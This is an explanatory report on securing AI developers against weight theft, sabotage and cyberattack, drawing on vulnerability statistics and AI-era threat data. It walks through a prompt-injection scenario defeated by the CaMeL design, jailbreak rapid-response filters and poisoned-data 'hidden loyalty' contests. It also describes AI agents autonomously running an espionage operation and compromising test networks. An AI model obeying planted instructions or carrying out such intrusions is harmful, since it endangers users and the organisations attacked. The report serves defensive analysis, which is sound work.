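Chaver estimates that about 120 people have made significant contributions to these problems, equivalent to 40 to 60 people working full time. Some 30 to 40 work on the theft of weights and algorithms, and 30 to 50 on training data and sabotage during development. By comparison, 150 to 200 work on protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks. Chaver argues that a newcomer has a better chance of making a difference on important problems that so few people work on than on crowded ones such as AI red teaming.

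The count is rough. Chaver calls the investigation relatively shallow and probably missed work that isn't public, possibly including much of what the labs do internally. The SL5 Task Force alone reports 100 people on its technical side, though many of them work at labs, data center companies or government agencies.

Money is becoming less scarce. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $400 million in AI safety donations from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026, although only part of that would go to security. Chaver thinks the main shortage is of experienced people, especially security engineers from leading labs, large cloud companies and national security. Developers need the same people for their ordinary defenses, so the case for moving them to neglected problems has to account for what those defenses would lose. Chaver also considers it reasonable to object that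 a problem may be neglected because it is intractable.

### Can a threat with no cases justify any budget?

Critics worry that once a developer starts paying to prevent attacks that have never happened, it has no reason to stop. Anyone can imagine a worse attack, and no one can prove it won't happen.

RAND accepted an attack route if evidence showed it had worked in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it was "nascent but likely," or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public. The vast majority of the 38 routes had worked in real attacks. RAND didn't assess hidden loyalties because its subject was theft, but they could have qualified only if the experts judged them likely. That is a weak basis, because the experts disagreed most about the most capable attackers.

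The rule excludes purely invented attacks, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on the rest. That depends partly on what the money is for. A red-team contest has a known cost, and the developer can stop if attackers keep failing even with generous help. An isolated data center is a much bigger commitment and needs much better evidence. The critics are right to object to budgets based only on the size of the imagined harm.

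### Does publishing attack research teach attackers?

Publishing an attack can teach attackers, but how much anyone learns depends on what they already knew. When Van Eck published in 1985, the states that had been eavesdropping for four decades learned little, while their targets found out what to guard against. Criminals, by contrast, have no secret research programs, so a published method with working code may save them months.

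Publication also does little good if nobody acts on it. Nevo and Lahav wrote in 2025 that developers had not sufficiently addressed many of the weaknesses described in the RAND report. After RAND warned about poor security in machine-learning software, Meta disclosed a critical flaw in its Llama Stack software that let attackers run code on the server holding the weights.

Researchers can describe a type of attack and its remedy without releasing the working tools. Secrecy is most useful for the details of a particular company's defenses. In the hidden-loyalty contests, for example, a red team has a large advantage if it can repeatedly test its poisoned data against the filter, so a company might publish its general filtering method but keep the filter itself private.

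## The case for defenses that do not depend on predicting the attack

The first two views require a developer to predict attacks, either from past attacks or from research. People who hold the third view think the choice between them is partly false, because some measures work against both documented and undocumented attacks. A developer can remove a flaw that a family of attacks relies on, limit what an attacker gains by getting in, or notice the damage and repair it quickly.

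### Removing a whole class of flaw

Many attacks on ordinary software exploit memory errors. Suppose a program written in C sets aside 100 bytes for a name and receives 200. C doesn't stop the program from writing the extra bytes over whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can take control. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the program checks the length and halts. Rust's compiler also rejects code that keeps using memory after releasing it, another common error. An attacker who has found a new way to exploit overflows can't use it against the Rust program, because the overflow never happens.

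Google has tried this at scale in Android, its phone operating system. Its engineers concentrated on new code, and by 2025 they were adding slightly more Rust than C++. Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of 70%.

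Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, and its Rust code 0.2. The Rust figure is based on a single bug in 5 million lines, which Google caught before release. If four more are still hidden, the density is 1 per million, a thousandth of the older figure. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage somewhat, because people have had longer to find errors in the older code. Using Rust also didn't slow the engineers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review, and Google had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

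Rust doesn't stop a programmer from forgetting to check a permission, so the flaw in Ray could have occurred in Rust too. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's threat intelligence group, found that memory errors accounted for roughly 35% of the zero-days exploited in 2025. Many of the others were simpler mistakes, such as failing to validate input in networking equipment.

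Developers have spent years hardening browsers. A modern browser runs each website's code in a sandbox, a process with very few permissions, so an attacker typically needs one flaw to take over that process and another to get out of it. Charrier and colleagues found that browsers accounted for less than 10% of exploited zero-days in 2025, a marked drop from 2021 and 2022. They think hardening is working but add that attackers have become better at hiding, which may have lowered the count.

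The attacks that did come to light are some evidence for the first explanation. All the sandbox escapes that Charrier and colleagues analyzed went through the operating system or the device's hardware, for example through the software that drives a particular graphics chip. None exploited a general weakness in the browser's own sandbox. Over the same period, operating systems' share of exploited zero-days rose from 33% in 2023 to 44% in 2025, so some attackers seem to have shifted from the browser to the operating system.

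### Proofs that cover every input

Testing a program shows only how it handles the inputs that somebody tried. A formal proof covers every input that fits its assumptions, but writing one used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work had four steps:

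1. Anthropic and Theorem took existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.
2. They restated each test as a claim about all inputs: given any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the claim.
4. Rocq, a proof-checking program, verified each step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

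EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions has roughly 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat.

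The proofs cover single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. x86 chips are much more common and harder to model. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete x86 program under Linux, so the gap in x86 coverage may close soon.

Ensuring that a proven program works correctly in practice will be harder. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and what to assume. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, gives an example. The blogger fuzzed a version of the zlib compression library that had been proved correct in Lean, another proof language, and found a buffer overflow in Lean's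 runtime, the supporting code underneath the library.

Proofs about the compiled program are less vulnerable to such surprises because they don't assume the compiler is free of bugs. But they still assume that the chip behaves as the proof models it. Rowhammer breaks that assumption by changing memory cells that the program never wrote to. A company with perfect proofs for all its software in 2014 would still have been exposed to Rowhammer.

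Nobody can yet define, in a form that a proof checker accepts, what it would mean for a language model never to be fooled. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) suggest proving things about the systems around the model instead, such as that a network can't upload more than a set amount of data. If the weights fill one terabyte and the limit is two gigabytes a day, a thief needs 500 days to get them out over the network, whether the break-in began with a phished password or an unknown flaw in a chip. But a valuable research idea may fit in one email, so the limit wouldn't stop it from getting out on the first day.

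### Limiting what a compromised part can do

The upload limit is an example of least privilege, the old rule that each person or program should have only the permissions its current task requires. Gekker and colleagues want to apply this rule to agents by giving each one a short-lived identity with permissions for a single task. Today an agent may inherit all of its user's permissions. With task-specific permissions, an agent that is booking a flight can't open the payroll, whatever text it reads on the airline's website.

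Having a person approve risky actions is an obvious addition, but agents can produce more requests than people have time to read, and tired reviewers approve things automatically. Using a second agent as the reviewer is weaker than using a second person, because models trained on similar data tend to miss the same things. If two people each miss 10% of bad requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both, whereas two copies of a model that miss the same requests still let through the full 10%.

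Narrow permissions are also not enough to protect an email assistant, which has to read strangers' messages and handle private files to do its job. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that keeps the strangers' text from influencing which actions the assistant takes.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the report he requested at the last meeting and says the details are in the meeting notes. An attacker has edited the notes and added an instruction to send the company's financial forecast to an outside address.

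1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: open the notes, find Bob's address and the name of the report, fetch the report, send it.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs that program line by line.
3. When the interpreter needs the address and the file name, it gives the notes to a second model. This model has no tools and can only fill in the two blanks.
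4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with the people who may see it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. One rule might allow a file to go only to people who already have access to it. If the email would break a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

The planted instruction can't add a step to the plan because the planning model never reads it. It can still change what the second model fills in the blanks with, so that model might return the attacker's address and the name of the forecast. The check in step 5 then stops the email because the attacker has no access to the forecast. Neither model has to recognize the attack, so rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker.

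An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set covering areas such as email, banking and travel, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL therefore failed 70 more tasks per 1,000, and it used nearly three times as many tokens. If one task in 1,000 would otherwise meet a planted instruction that works, then, ignoring the cost of the extra tokens, CaMeL is worth using when that attack would do more harm than about 70 failed tasks. A leaked forecast would probably do far more harm than that, and a false calendar entry far less.

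Some of the lost tasks are hard to recover. For example, an assistant can't plan "do whatever my boss's email asks" without reading the email. CaMeL also doesn't prevent an attacker from falsifying content. Hidden text could make the second model summarize a hostile contract as harmless, and the user might sign it. Somebody also has to write rules that are strict enough to protect the user, but not so strict that the user gets tired of approving exceptions and stops checking them carefully.

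### Detecting and repairing quickly

A developer can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to limit how long they keep working. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this approach on jailbreaks in *Rapid Response* (2024). They gave the defender one example each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model write many variations, and trained an input filter on the results. The filter cut the success rate of those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of related variants the defender hadn't seen by a factor of more than 15.

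Those variants came from a fixed test set, so the experiment didn't include an adaptive attacker. The filter delays such an attacker, and the defender has to keep repeating the process.

Anthropic began using a similar process in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections to keep it from helping people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The company used filters to screen conversations in real time, paid outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and planned to train new filters on synthetic jailbreaks resembling the ones it discovered. Repairs to a company's wider systems are usually slower. Gekker and colleagues suggest two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for high-priority ones as an example of reasonable deadlines after a red-team exercise.

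Detection often takes longer than repair, and when it does, it deserves more of the money. Suppose a jailbreak works 20 times a day, the developer needs nine days to notice it, and retraining the filter takes one more. The jailbreak succeeds 200 times before the fix. Halving the retraining time would prevent 10 of those successes, while halving the detection time would prevent 90.

Attackers deliberately choose places that defenders don't monitor. Charrier and colleagues report that most routers and similar devices at the edge of a company's network can't run the usual detection software. They counted 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and think the true number is higher. Fast repair also helps much less against the theft of weights, since fixing the vulnerability only prevents the next theft.

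### How experts ranked the options

There are far more of these measures than any developer can afford. Gekker and colleagues, a group led by researchers at RAND and the AI security company Irregular, tried to rank them along with other projects for the whole field. They began with a list of 60 possible projects, which grew to 68. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of each one from 1 to 5. The researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide, and took the average. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts they could find. They then calculated

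cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term divides the credit equally among everyone working on a problem, including the newcomer.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Incident response plans | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| Using AI to write more secure code | 41.00 | 0.12 |
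| Permission frameworks for agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Proofs that an AI can't take certain actions | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |

The experts rated confidential computing almost five times as important as the resource hub. Yet the hub came out more than 100 times as cost-effective, because the formula's denominator is about 4 for the hub and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the cheap projects are basic tools the field still lacks, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large partnerships or deep technical research. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage scored highest for importance, but no developer can adopt one on its own.

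The exact order deserves little weight. Changing one person's rating from 4 to 5 adds 90 points to the total, which raises the average across 14 people by about 6.4. Two such changes would have lifted the tenth most important project to first place. Irregular also sells red-teaming and auditing, which the agenda recommends. The authors disclosed this, and RAND had reviewers without a financial interest check whether it had influenced the recommendations.

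The results for the third view are mixed. Five of the ten most important projects try to build defenses that don't depend on predicting the attack (the last four in the table and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights), but all five scored 0.12 or less on cost-effectiveness. The score for proofs may already be out of date, because the experts rated the effort before Anthropic and Theorem published their results. But the experts were rating a harder goal, proving that an AI can't do things like copy itself out of a data center.

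Low cost-effectiveness is also a weaker objection than it seems, because a developer with $20 million would soon run out of cheap projects and have to choose among the expensive ones. A good resource hub, for example, needs to be built only once.

### What still needs predicting

A developer deciding which of these defenses to prioritize still has to predict how likely each attack is and how much damage it would do. For example, CaMeL protects an agent's users from planted instructions, while an upload limit protects the model's weights from thieves.

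These defenses also depend on earlier work. Rust's designers could rule out memory errors because programmers had spent decades documenting them, and CaMeL appeared years after researchers first described prompt injection. A developer can stop an attack without knowing its details, but somebody must first have identified the type of flaw or harm.

Some attacks also use only the access a product is meant to provide. A rival who copies a model by collecting its answers sends the same kind of requests as a paying customer. The developer can limit the number of requests or watch for odd patterns, but restricting the answers enough to make copying useless would also remove most of the product's value to customers. Jailbreaks are similar, because the attacker uses the same chat window as any other user.

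Each of these defenses at least rests on assumptions that a researcher can test. Browser sandboxes rely on the operating system and graphics drivers, proofs rely on a model of the chip, and CaMeL relies on the company's rules. A lab that has closed the documented routes but doesn't know which new attacks to study could start by trying to break those assumptions.

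## How often known and unknown flaws are exploited in ordinary software

Each of the three views rests on assumptions about how often attackers reuse old methods and how often they find new ones. Ordinary software has the longest record to check these assumptions against. That record also applies directly to AI developers, whose mail servers, laptops and cloud accounts run much the same programs as everyone else's.

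### Attackers ignore most disclosed flaws

The share of disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploit depends on what counts as exploitation. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free public forecast, counts any attempt that network sensors detect, including harmless automated probes. CISA's KEV catalog uses a stricter standard and had 1,526 entries in February 2026, according to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security incidents by the US telecommunications company Verizon.

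Two other counts cover narrower groups of flaws. *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, covers newly disclosed flaws that score at least 7 out of 10 for severity. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count of flaws found with AI, made by the research company VulnCheck.

| Flaws | Evidence required | Share exploited |
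|---|---|---|
| All disclosed flaws | Any detected attempt, ever | About 5–6% |
| All disclosed flaws | An entry in the KEV catalog | About 0.6% |
| Severe flaws disclosed in 2025 | Confirmed exploitation | 0.8% |
| Flaws discovered with AI | Exploitation in the wild | 1% |

The KEV share is based on an assumed total of about 275,000 vulnerabilities, which is Mell and colleagues' March 2024 count plus 25,000 a year, the rate they reported. Disclosures have since sped up, so the true share is probably lower.

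By any of these measures, attackers use only a small share of known flaws, so a developer that treated every disclosed flaw as equally urgent would waste most of its effort. The argument for putting documented attacks first therefore supports prioritizing the flaws that attackers use, not all known flaws.

The percentages are a poor basis for a budget, though, because they depend on how hard researchers look for flaws. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, describes figures from Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit. Disclosures rose 105% in a year as AI models searched through old code, while additions to the KEV catalog rose 37%. The exploited share therefore fell by about a third (1.37 / 2.05 ≈ 0.67), but defenders still faced 37% more newly listed flaws.

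Microsoft averaged about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June 2026 and published 1,415 in October. Attackers had exploited one of the 1,415 by the time of release, and they may exploit others later. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has searched the old code for flaws.

### Forecasting which flaws attackers will use

EPSS gives each CVE a score between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model compares features of the flaw, such as the product it affects and whether working attack code is public, with those of flaws that attackers have targeted before. The scores change daily as new information arrives. Mell and colleagues combined forecasts of this kind to calculate the risk for whole classes of flaw.

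The scores help when a team can't patch everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 10,000 unpatched flaws and attackers will try 500 of them. Patching 1,000 at random would fix about 50 of the 500. If the 1,000 highest-scoring flaws include 400 of the 500, patching those instead would fix eight times as many.

But EPSS often gives little warning. Researchers found in 2025 that fewer than 20% of exploited flaws had scored above 0.5 before they entered the KEV catalog, so a company that patched only flaws above that score would have been late to patch most of them.

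Part of the explanation is that 0.5 is a very high score for a 30-day forecast. A flaw with a steady 10% chance of exploitation every 30 days has about a 72% chance over 12 such periods (1 − 0.9¹²), yet it never scores above 0.1. Attackers also often use zero-days before they have a CVE number, and EPSS can't score a flaw without one. EPSS is more useful for ranking a backlog of flaws than for predicting the next attack, and a sensible cutoff would be well below 0.5.

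Attackers are also more likely to exploit a flaw if they have done so recently. Verizon modeled about 1,000 exploited vulnerabilities over six years to estimate the chance that attackers would return to each one within 30 days. That chance roughly halved after 30 days without activity, halved again at 90 days, and halved once more at about nine months. After about a year, it was no higher than for a flaw that attackers had never exploited.

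Attackers continue to exploit many old flaws. Of the 1,526 entries in the KEV catalog, 991 showed some exploitation activity in the past 12 months. Attackers targeted nearly half of those 991 almost every day of the year, and 80% of the flaws targeted this often dated from before 2024. A developer that responds only to the latest disclosures will miss these older flaws.

### How slowly companies fix known flaws

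Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier. Exploitation overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years.

Meanwhile, organizations were getting worse at patching. Verizon examined the KEV flaws that scanners had found at more than 13,000 organizations. The organizations had completely fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. They had fixed 58% on only some machines and had not fixed 16% at all. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

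The growing number of flaws to fix seems to have been the main cause. The median organization had 16 KEV flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. In a larger dataset from one of Verizon's partners, the number of cases (one flaw on one machine) grew from 69 million in 2022 to 527 million in 2025, although the number of organizations hardly changed.

In that dataset, 60–70% of cases were still open a week after detection in every year from 2022 to 2025, however mature the organization and despite three years of investment in tools and procedures. Verizon suggests that this may be close to the limit of how fast organizations can patch. If so, a developer that already patches quickly would gain little by hiring more people to do it. It would gain more by choosing better which flaws to fix first and by putting fewer systems on the public internet.

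The 31% figure combines known flaws with zero-days, so it is weaker evidence for the documented-attacks view than it looks. Verizon also collected more data in bulk from large extortion campaigns, in which a single flaw can lead to many breaches. But phishing began another 16% of breaches, stolen credentials 13%, and pretexting, in which the attacker deceives the victim in a live conversation, 6%. All three are documented attacks, and together they would have caused slightly more breaches than zero-days even if every flaw in the 31% had been a zero-day.

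The ranking of entry points depends on whose cases are counted. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) found that attackers logged in with a valid account that lacked multifactor authentication in 43.9% of the company's own cases and exploited a vulnerability in 24.6%. For the entry point, Verizon records only the first step that investigators can establish, but it found stolen credentials at some point in 39% of breaches.

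### Zero-days cause many breaches per flaw

The opposing evidence includes Google's count of zero-days, in which Charrier and colleagues found 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. That is very few compared with the tens of thousands of vulnerabilities researchers disclose each year, but attackers can use a single zero-day against many victims.

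Mandiant, Google's incident response business, saw this in its investigations. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the three vulnerabilities that Mandiant's investigators met most often in 2025 had all started as zero-days:

- In SAP NetWeaver, a missing permission check let strangers upload files. Several groups used it before SAP released a patch in April.
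- In Oracle E-Business Suite, a faulty identity check let outsiders run their own code. An extortion gang stole companies' documents and began sending demands in September.
- In Microsoft SharePoint, the server trusted stored data that an attacker could tamper with. At least two groups exploited this flaw before the patch.

Fast patching could not have protected the earliest victims. Charrier and colleagues report that attackers were exploiting the Oracle software by August 9, weeks before a patch existed, and that suspicious activity went back to July 10.

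Patching would have protected later victims, however. Three more groups started using the SharePoint flaw after Microsoft had fixed it, and suspected Chinese espionage groups did the same with the SAP flaw. Each flaw was a zero-day for some victims and a known flaw for others. A developer dividing a budget between the two would want to know how many companies were victims of each kind, which can't be determined from counts of flaws.

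States are also no longer the only users of zero-days. For the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more of them to commercial spyware vendors and their customers than to state espionage groups. They linked nine to criminals seeking money, up from five in 2024, and at least ten to espionage groups connected to China. One campaign linked to China targeted technology companies' source code and internal development documents, which the attackers could use to find more flaws in those companies' products.

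This evidence doesn't strongly support anticipatory research by the companies that run the software. An AI lab that uses SharePoint has little chance of finding the next SharePoint flaw before attackers do. The three most exploited vulnerabilities in Mandiant's data were all in internet-facing business servers, so the lab could protect itself better by taking such servers off the public internet and limiting what an intruder could reach from them.

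### What a time to exploit of minus seven days means

Mandiant also measures time to exploit, the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation. A negative number means exploitation came first. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, and Mandiant estimates −7 days for 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the latest figure to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released."

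The average time to exploit includes only flaws that attackers have exploited, which leaves out the great majority of disclosed vulnerabilities. It therefore doesn't mean that attackers exploit most flaws before a patch comes out.

Nor does it follow that attackers got to most of the exploited flaws before the patch, because a few very early cases can pull a mean below zero. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it. The mean is

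(9 × 10 − 160) / 10 = −7 days

even though nine of the ten flaws had a patch first. A median, or simply the share of exploited flaws that began as zero-days, would be a better guide to how often patching comes too late.

Google counted 127 vulnerabilities that were disclosed and exploited in 2025. If that count follows the same rules as its count of 90 zero-days, which is uncertain, about 71% of the 127 were zero-days. The share would be lower if the count included older flaws, such as the hundreds in the KEV catalog that attackers still try almost daily. Zero-days are rare among disclosed flaws but may well be the majority of those exploited in the year of disclosure.

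A developer can't solve that problem by patching faster. In Rapid7's figures, the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the KEV catalog fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, which suggests that the time available to patch other flaws is shrinking too. Most companies take weeks to finish a fix.

### Most zero-days are familiar mistakes

Charrier and colleagues sorted the 2025 zero-days by type and found mostly "known, yet prolific, problems." Besides the memory errors that made up about 35%, attackers used:

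- injection flaws, in which a program mistakes an attacker's text for a command
- deserialization flaws, like the one in SharePoint, in which a program rebuilds an object from stored data without checking that the data is safe
- missing or faulty checks on who a user is and what the user may do
- design mistakes, in which the software works as its developers intended but the intended behavior is unsafe

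In the terms used here, nearly all of these were new flaws of known classes. The three that Mandiant met most often certainly were.

The closest thing to a new class of flaw in Google's review was an Android bug that let attackers escape the Chrome browser's sandbox and take over a highly privileged system process. Charrier and colleagues write that this type of flaw and the route to it may be new to the public, but they had seen attackers use the same route before with related flaws.

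The types of flaw in the KEV catalog are just as familiar. Verizon classified the programming mistakes behind the KEV flaws that scanners found at about 12,000 organizations. Memory-safety errors turned up at 89% of the organizations and access-control errors at 85%. A well-known tutorial on exploiting one kind of memory error came out in 1996, and Verizon expresses some exasperation that the industry still has this problem. Mell and colleagues similarly found that attackers were certain to exploit at least one cross-site scripting flaw in any given week.

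Software makers are slow to remove these mistakes even when they know about them. In separate data from companies with mature development processes, developers typically took six to seven months to fix half of the flaws in each of the three most widespread categories. For improper input validation, which means failing to check what a user submits, they took just over 13 months.

An AI developer can be fairly confident about what kind of mistake will cause the next zero-day in its own code, even though it can't predict which line will contain it. Memory-safe languages and systematic permission checks would prevent many zero-days without any research into unknown attacks.

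### What the rates leave out

Undetected attacks distort these figures, as they do any record of attacks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before discovery, but 122 days in espionage cases. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program used in espionage, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so when they discover a longer intrusion, they have no record of the break-in and can't tell whether the method was old or new.

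Missing logs probably bias the figures toward documented attacks. Mandiant found that exploits began 32% of intrusions, but that figure covers only cases in which investigators could identify how the attacker got in, and sophisticated attackers are more likely to have destroyed the evidence. Victims also often learn of an intrusion from someone else. In 34% of Mandiant's cases an outside organization told the victim, and in another 14% the attacker did, often to demand a ransom, whereas spies have no reason to reveal themselves.

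The rates also don't measure the size of the loss. Verizon counts the theft of a small shop's customer list and the theft of a company's most valuable secrets as one breach each. The median ransom in its data was $139,875, and 69% of ransomware victims paid nothing. Suppose a developer suffers nine breaches through known flaws that cost $140,000 each, and one through a zero-day that costs $20 million. Known flaws account for 90% of the breaches but only about 6% of the losses. These costs are invented, but a frontier model's weights could be worth far more than $20 million.

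New classes of attack are the largest gap in the data. The KEV catalog requires a CVE number and a clear remedy, and a fundamentally new kind of weakness may have neither. Because the standard types of flaw are so broad, an unfamiliar attack may also appear in the statistics as a slightly unusual example of a familiar one, or not appear at all. The data are good evidence that ordinary attackers rarely need a new class of attack, but much weaker evidence about how often new classes appear.

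### What attackers have done with AI so far

AI could make these rates obsolete by helping attackers carry out old attacks much faster, or by helping people carry out new ones they could never have developed alone. Some of the most direct evidence comes from users whom AI companies have caught misusing their models.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its model Claude in malicious cyber activity. They matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attackers' methods. About 69% of the accounts wanted help developing tools, mostly malware, and 65% wanted help disguising files. Only 6.5% used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

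Verizon analyzed 11 months of the same data, covering 793 attackers, and found that they mostly used AI to do familiar things with less effort. For each technique, it counted the malicious programs and hacking tools already known to use it, and the median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example.

Attacks that AI made easier did not always succeed more often. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted attempts to break in, but its share of actual breaches has barely moved in years. Verizon suggests that AI helps weaker groups write better in their targets' language without making organizations more likely to fall for the message. Mandiant reached a similar conclusion about 2025 as a whole. Kutscher does not consider it the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI," and blames ordinary human and systemic failures for the vast majority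 of them.

The 2.5% figure can't show how often attackers used AI to create new classes of attack. Guru and colleagues sorted every action into a catalog of existing techniques, so they would have put an action from a new class into the nearest existing category. Verizon acknowledges that "rare" here means uncommon within the catalog, not new. The sample also includes only people Anthropic caught, so an attacker running a downloaded open-weight model on a private server would never appear in it.

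### Signs that the risk is rising

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's skill and intent, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers were also asking for less help with building tools and more with work inside networks they had already entered, such as finding user accounts and extracting data automatically.

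The increase may be partly due to how it was measured. Guru and colleagues say that better detection could have contributed, and Claude itself graded the attackers' technical skill. Verizon reports that less than 1% of the attackers in its version of the data were in the high or critical categories, so most of the change was probably from low to medium.

The most dangerous case is hard to identify by counting techniques. An espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 after breaking into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because an AI agent carried out most of the operation and made tactical decisions, while people set the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data.

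Each step of that operation was familiar, so defenses against those steps still apply, but they have to work at the speed of software. A monitoring team that expects an intruder to spend days exploring the network may not look at the first alert until after an agent has finished. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for this kind of orchestration, which its current catalog lacks.

Verizon warned that its assessment of AI "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published." TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* points out that the data predate Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that marked a large jump in hacking ability in spring 2026.

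Figures from later in 2026 show a faster pace but not yet a different kind of attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 210, two-thirds more than in 2025.

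Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks "rather than a flood of new zero-days." Its researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and public announcements, which reveal flaws that can still be exploited at companies that haven't installed the patches. If they are right, AI's first large effect on the exploitation figures came from making known flaws dangerous sooner, which is a reason to spend more on defending against them.

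### What the newest models can do

Tests of AI models suggest that much bigger changes are possible. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get in attacking them on its own. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

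Eight months later, AISI had a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now.

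The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders tried to stop them, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. But the models found routes the designers had not planned, and the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models look for zero-days in real software and hardware.

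| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success on the hard challenges more than doubled from one model to the next, but neither model solved any of the elite ones. Well-protected targets may therefore remain difficult to attack for a while after ordinary ones have become easy.

OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict what the public does with their strongest models, but they can't restrict other developers' open-weight models. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber skills, and it has since measured smaller gaps. It cautions that these measurements don't show whether open-weight models will match the leading models' most recent jumps in skill. If they do so with a similar delay, attackers could have unrestricted models as capable as GPT-6.2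 Astra before the end of 2027.

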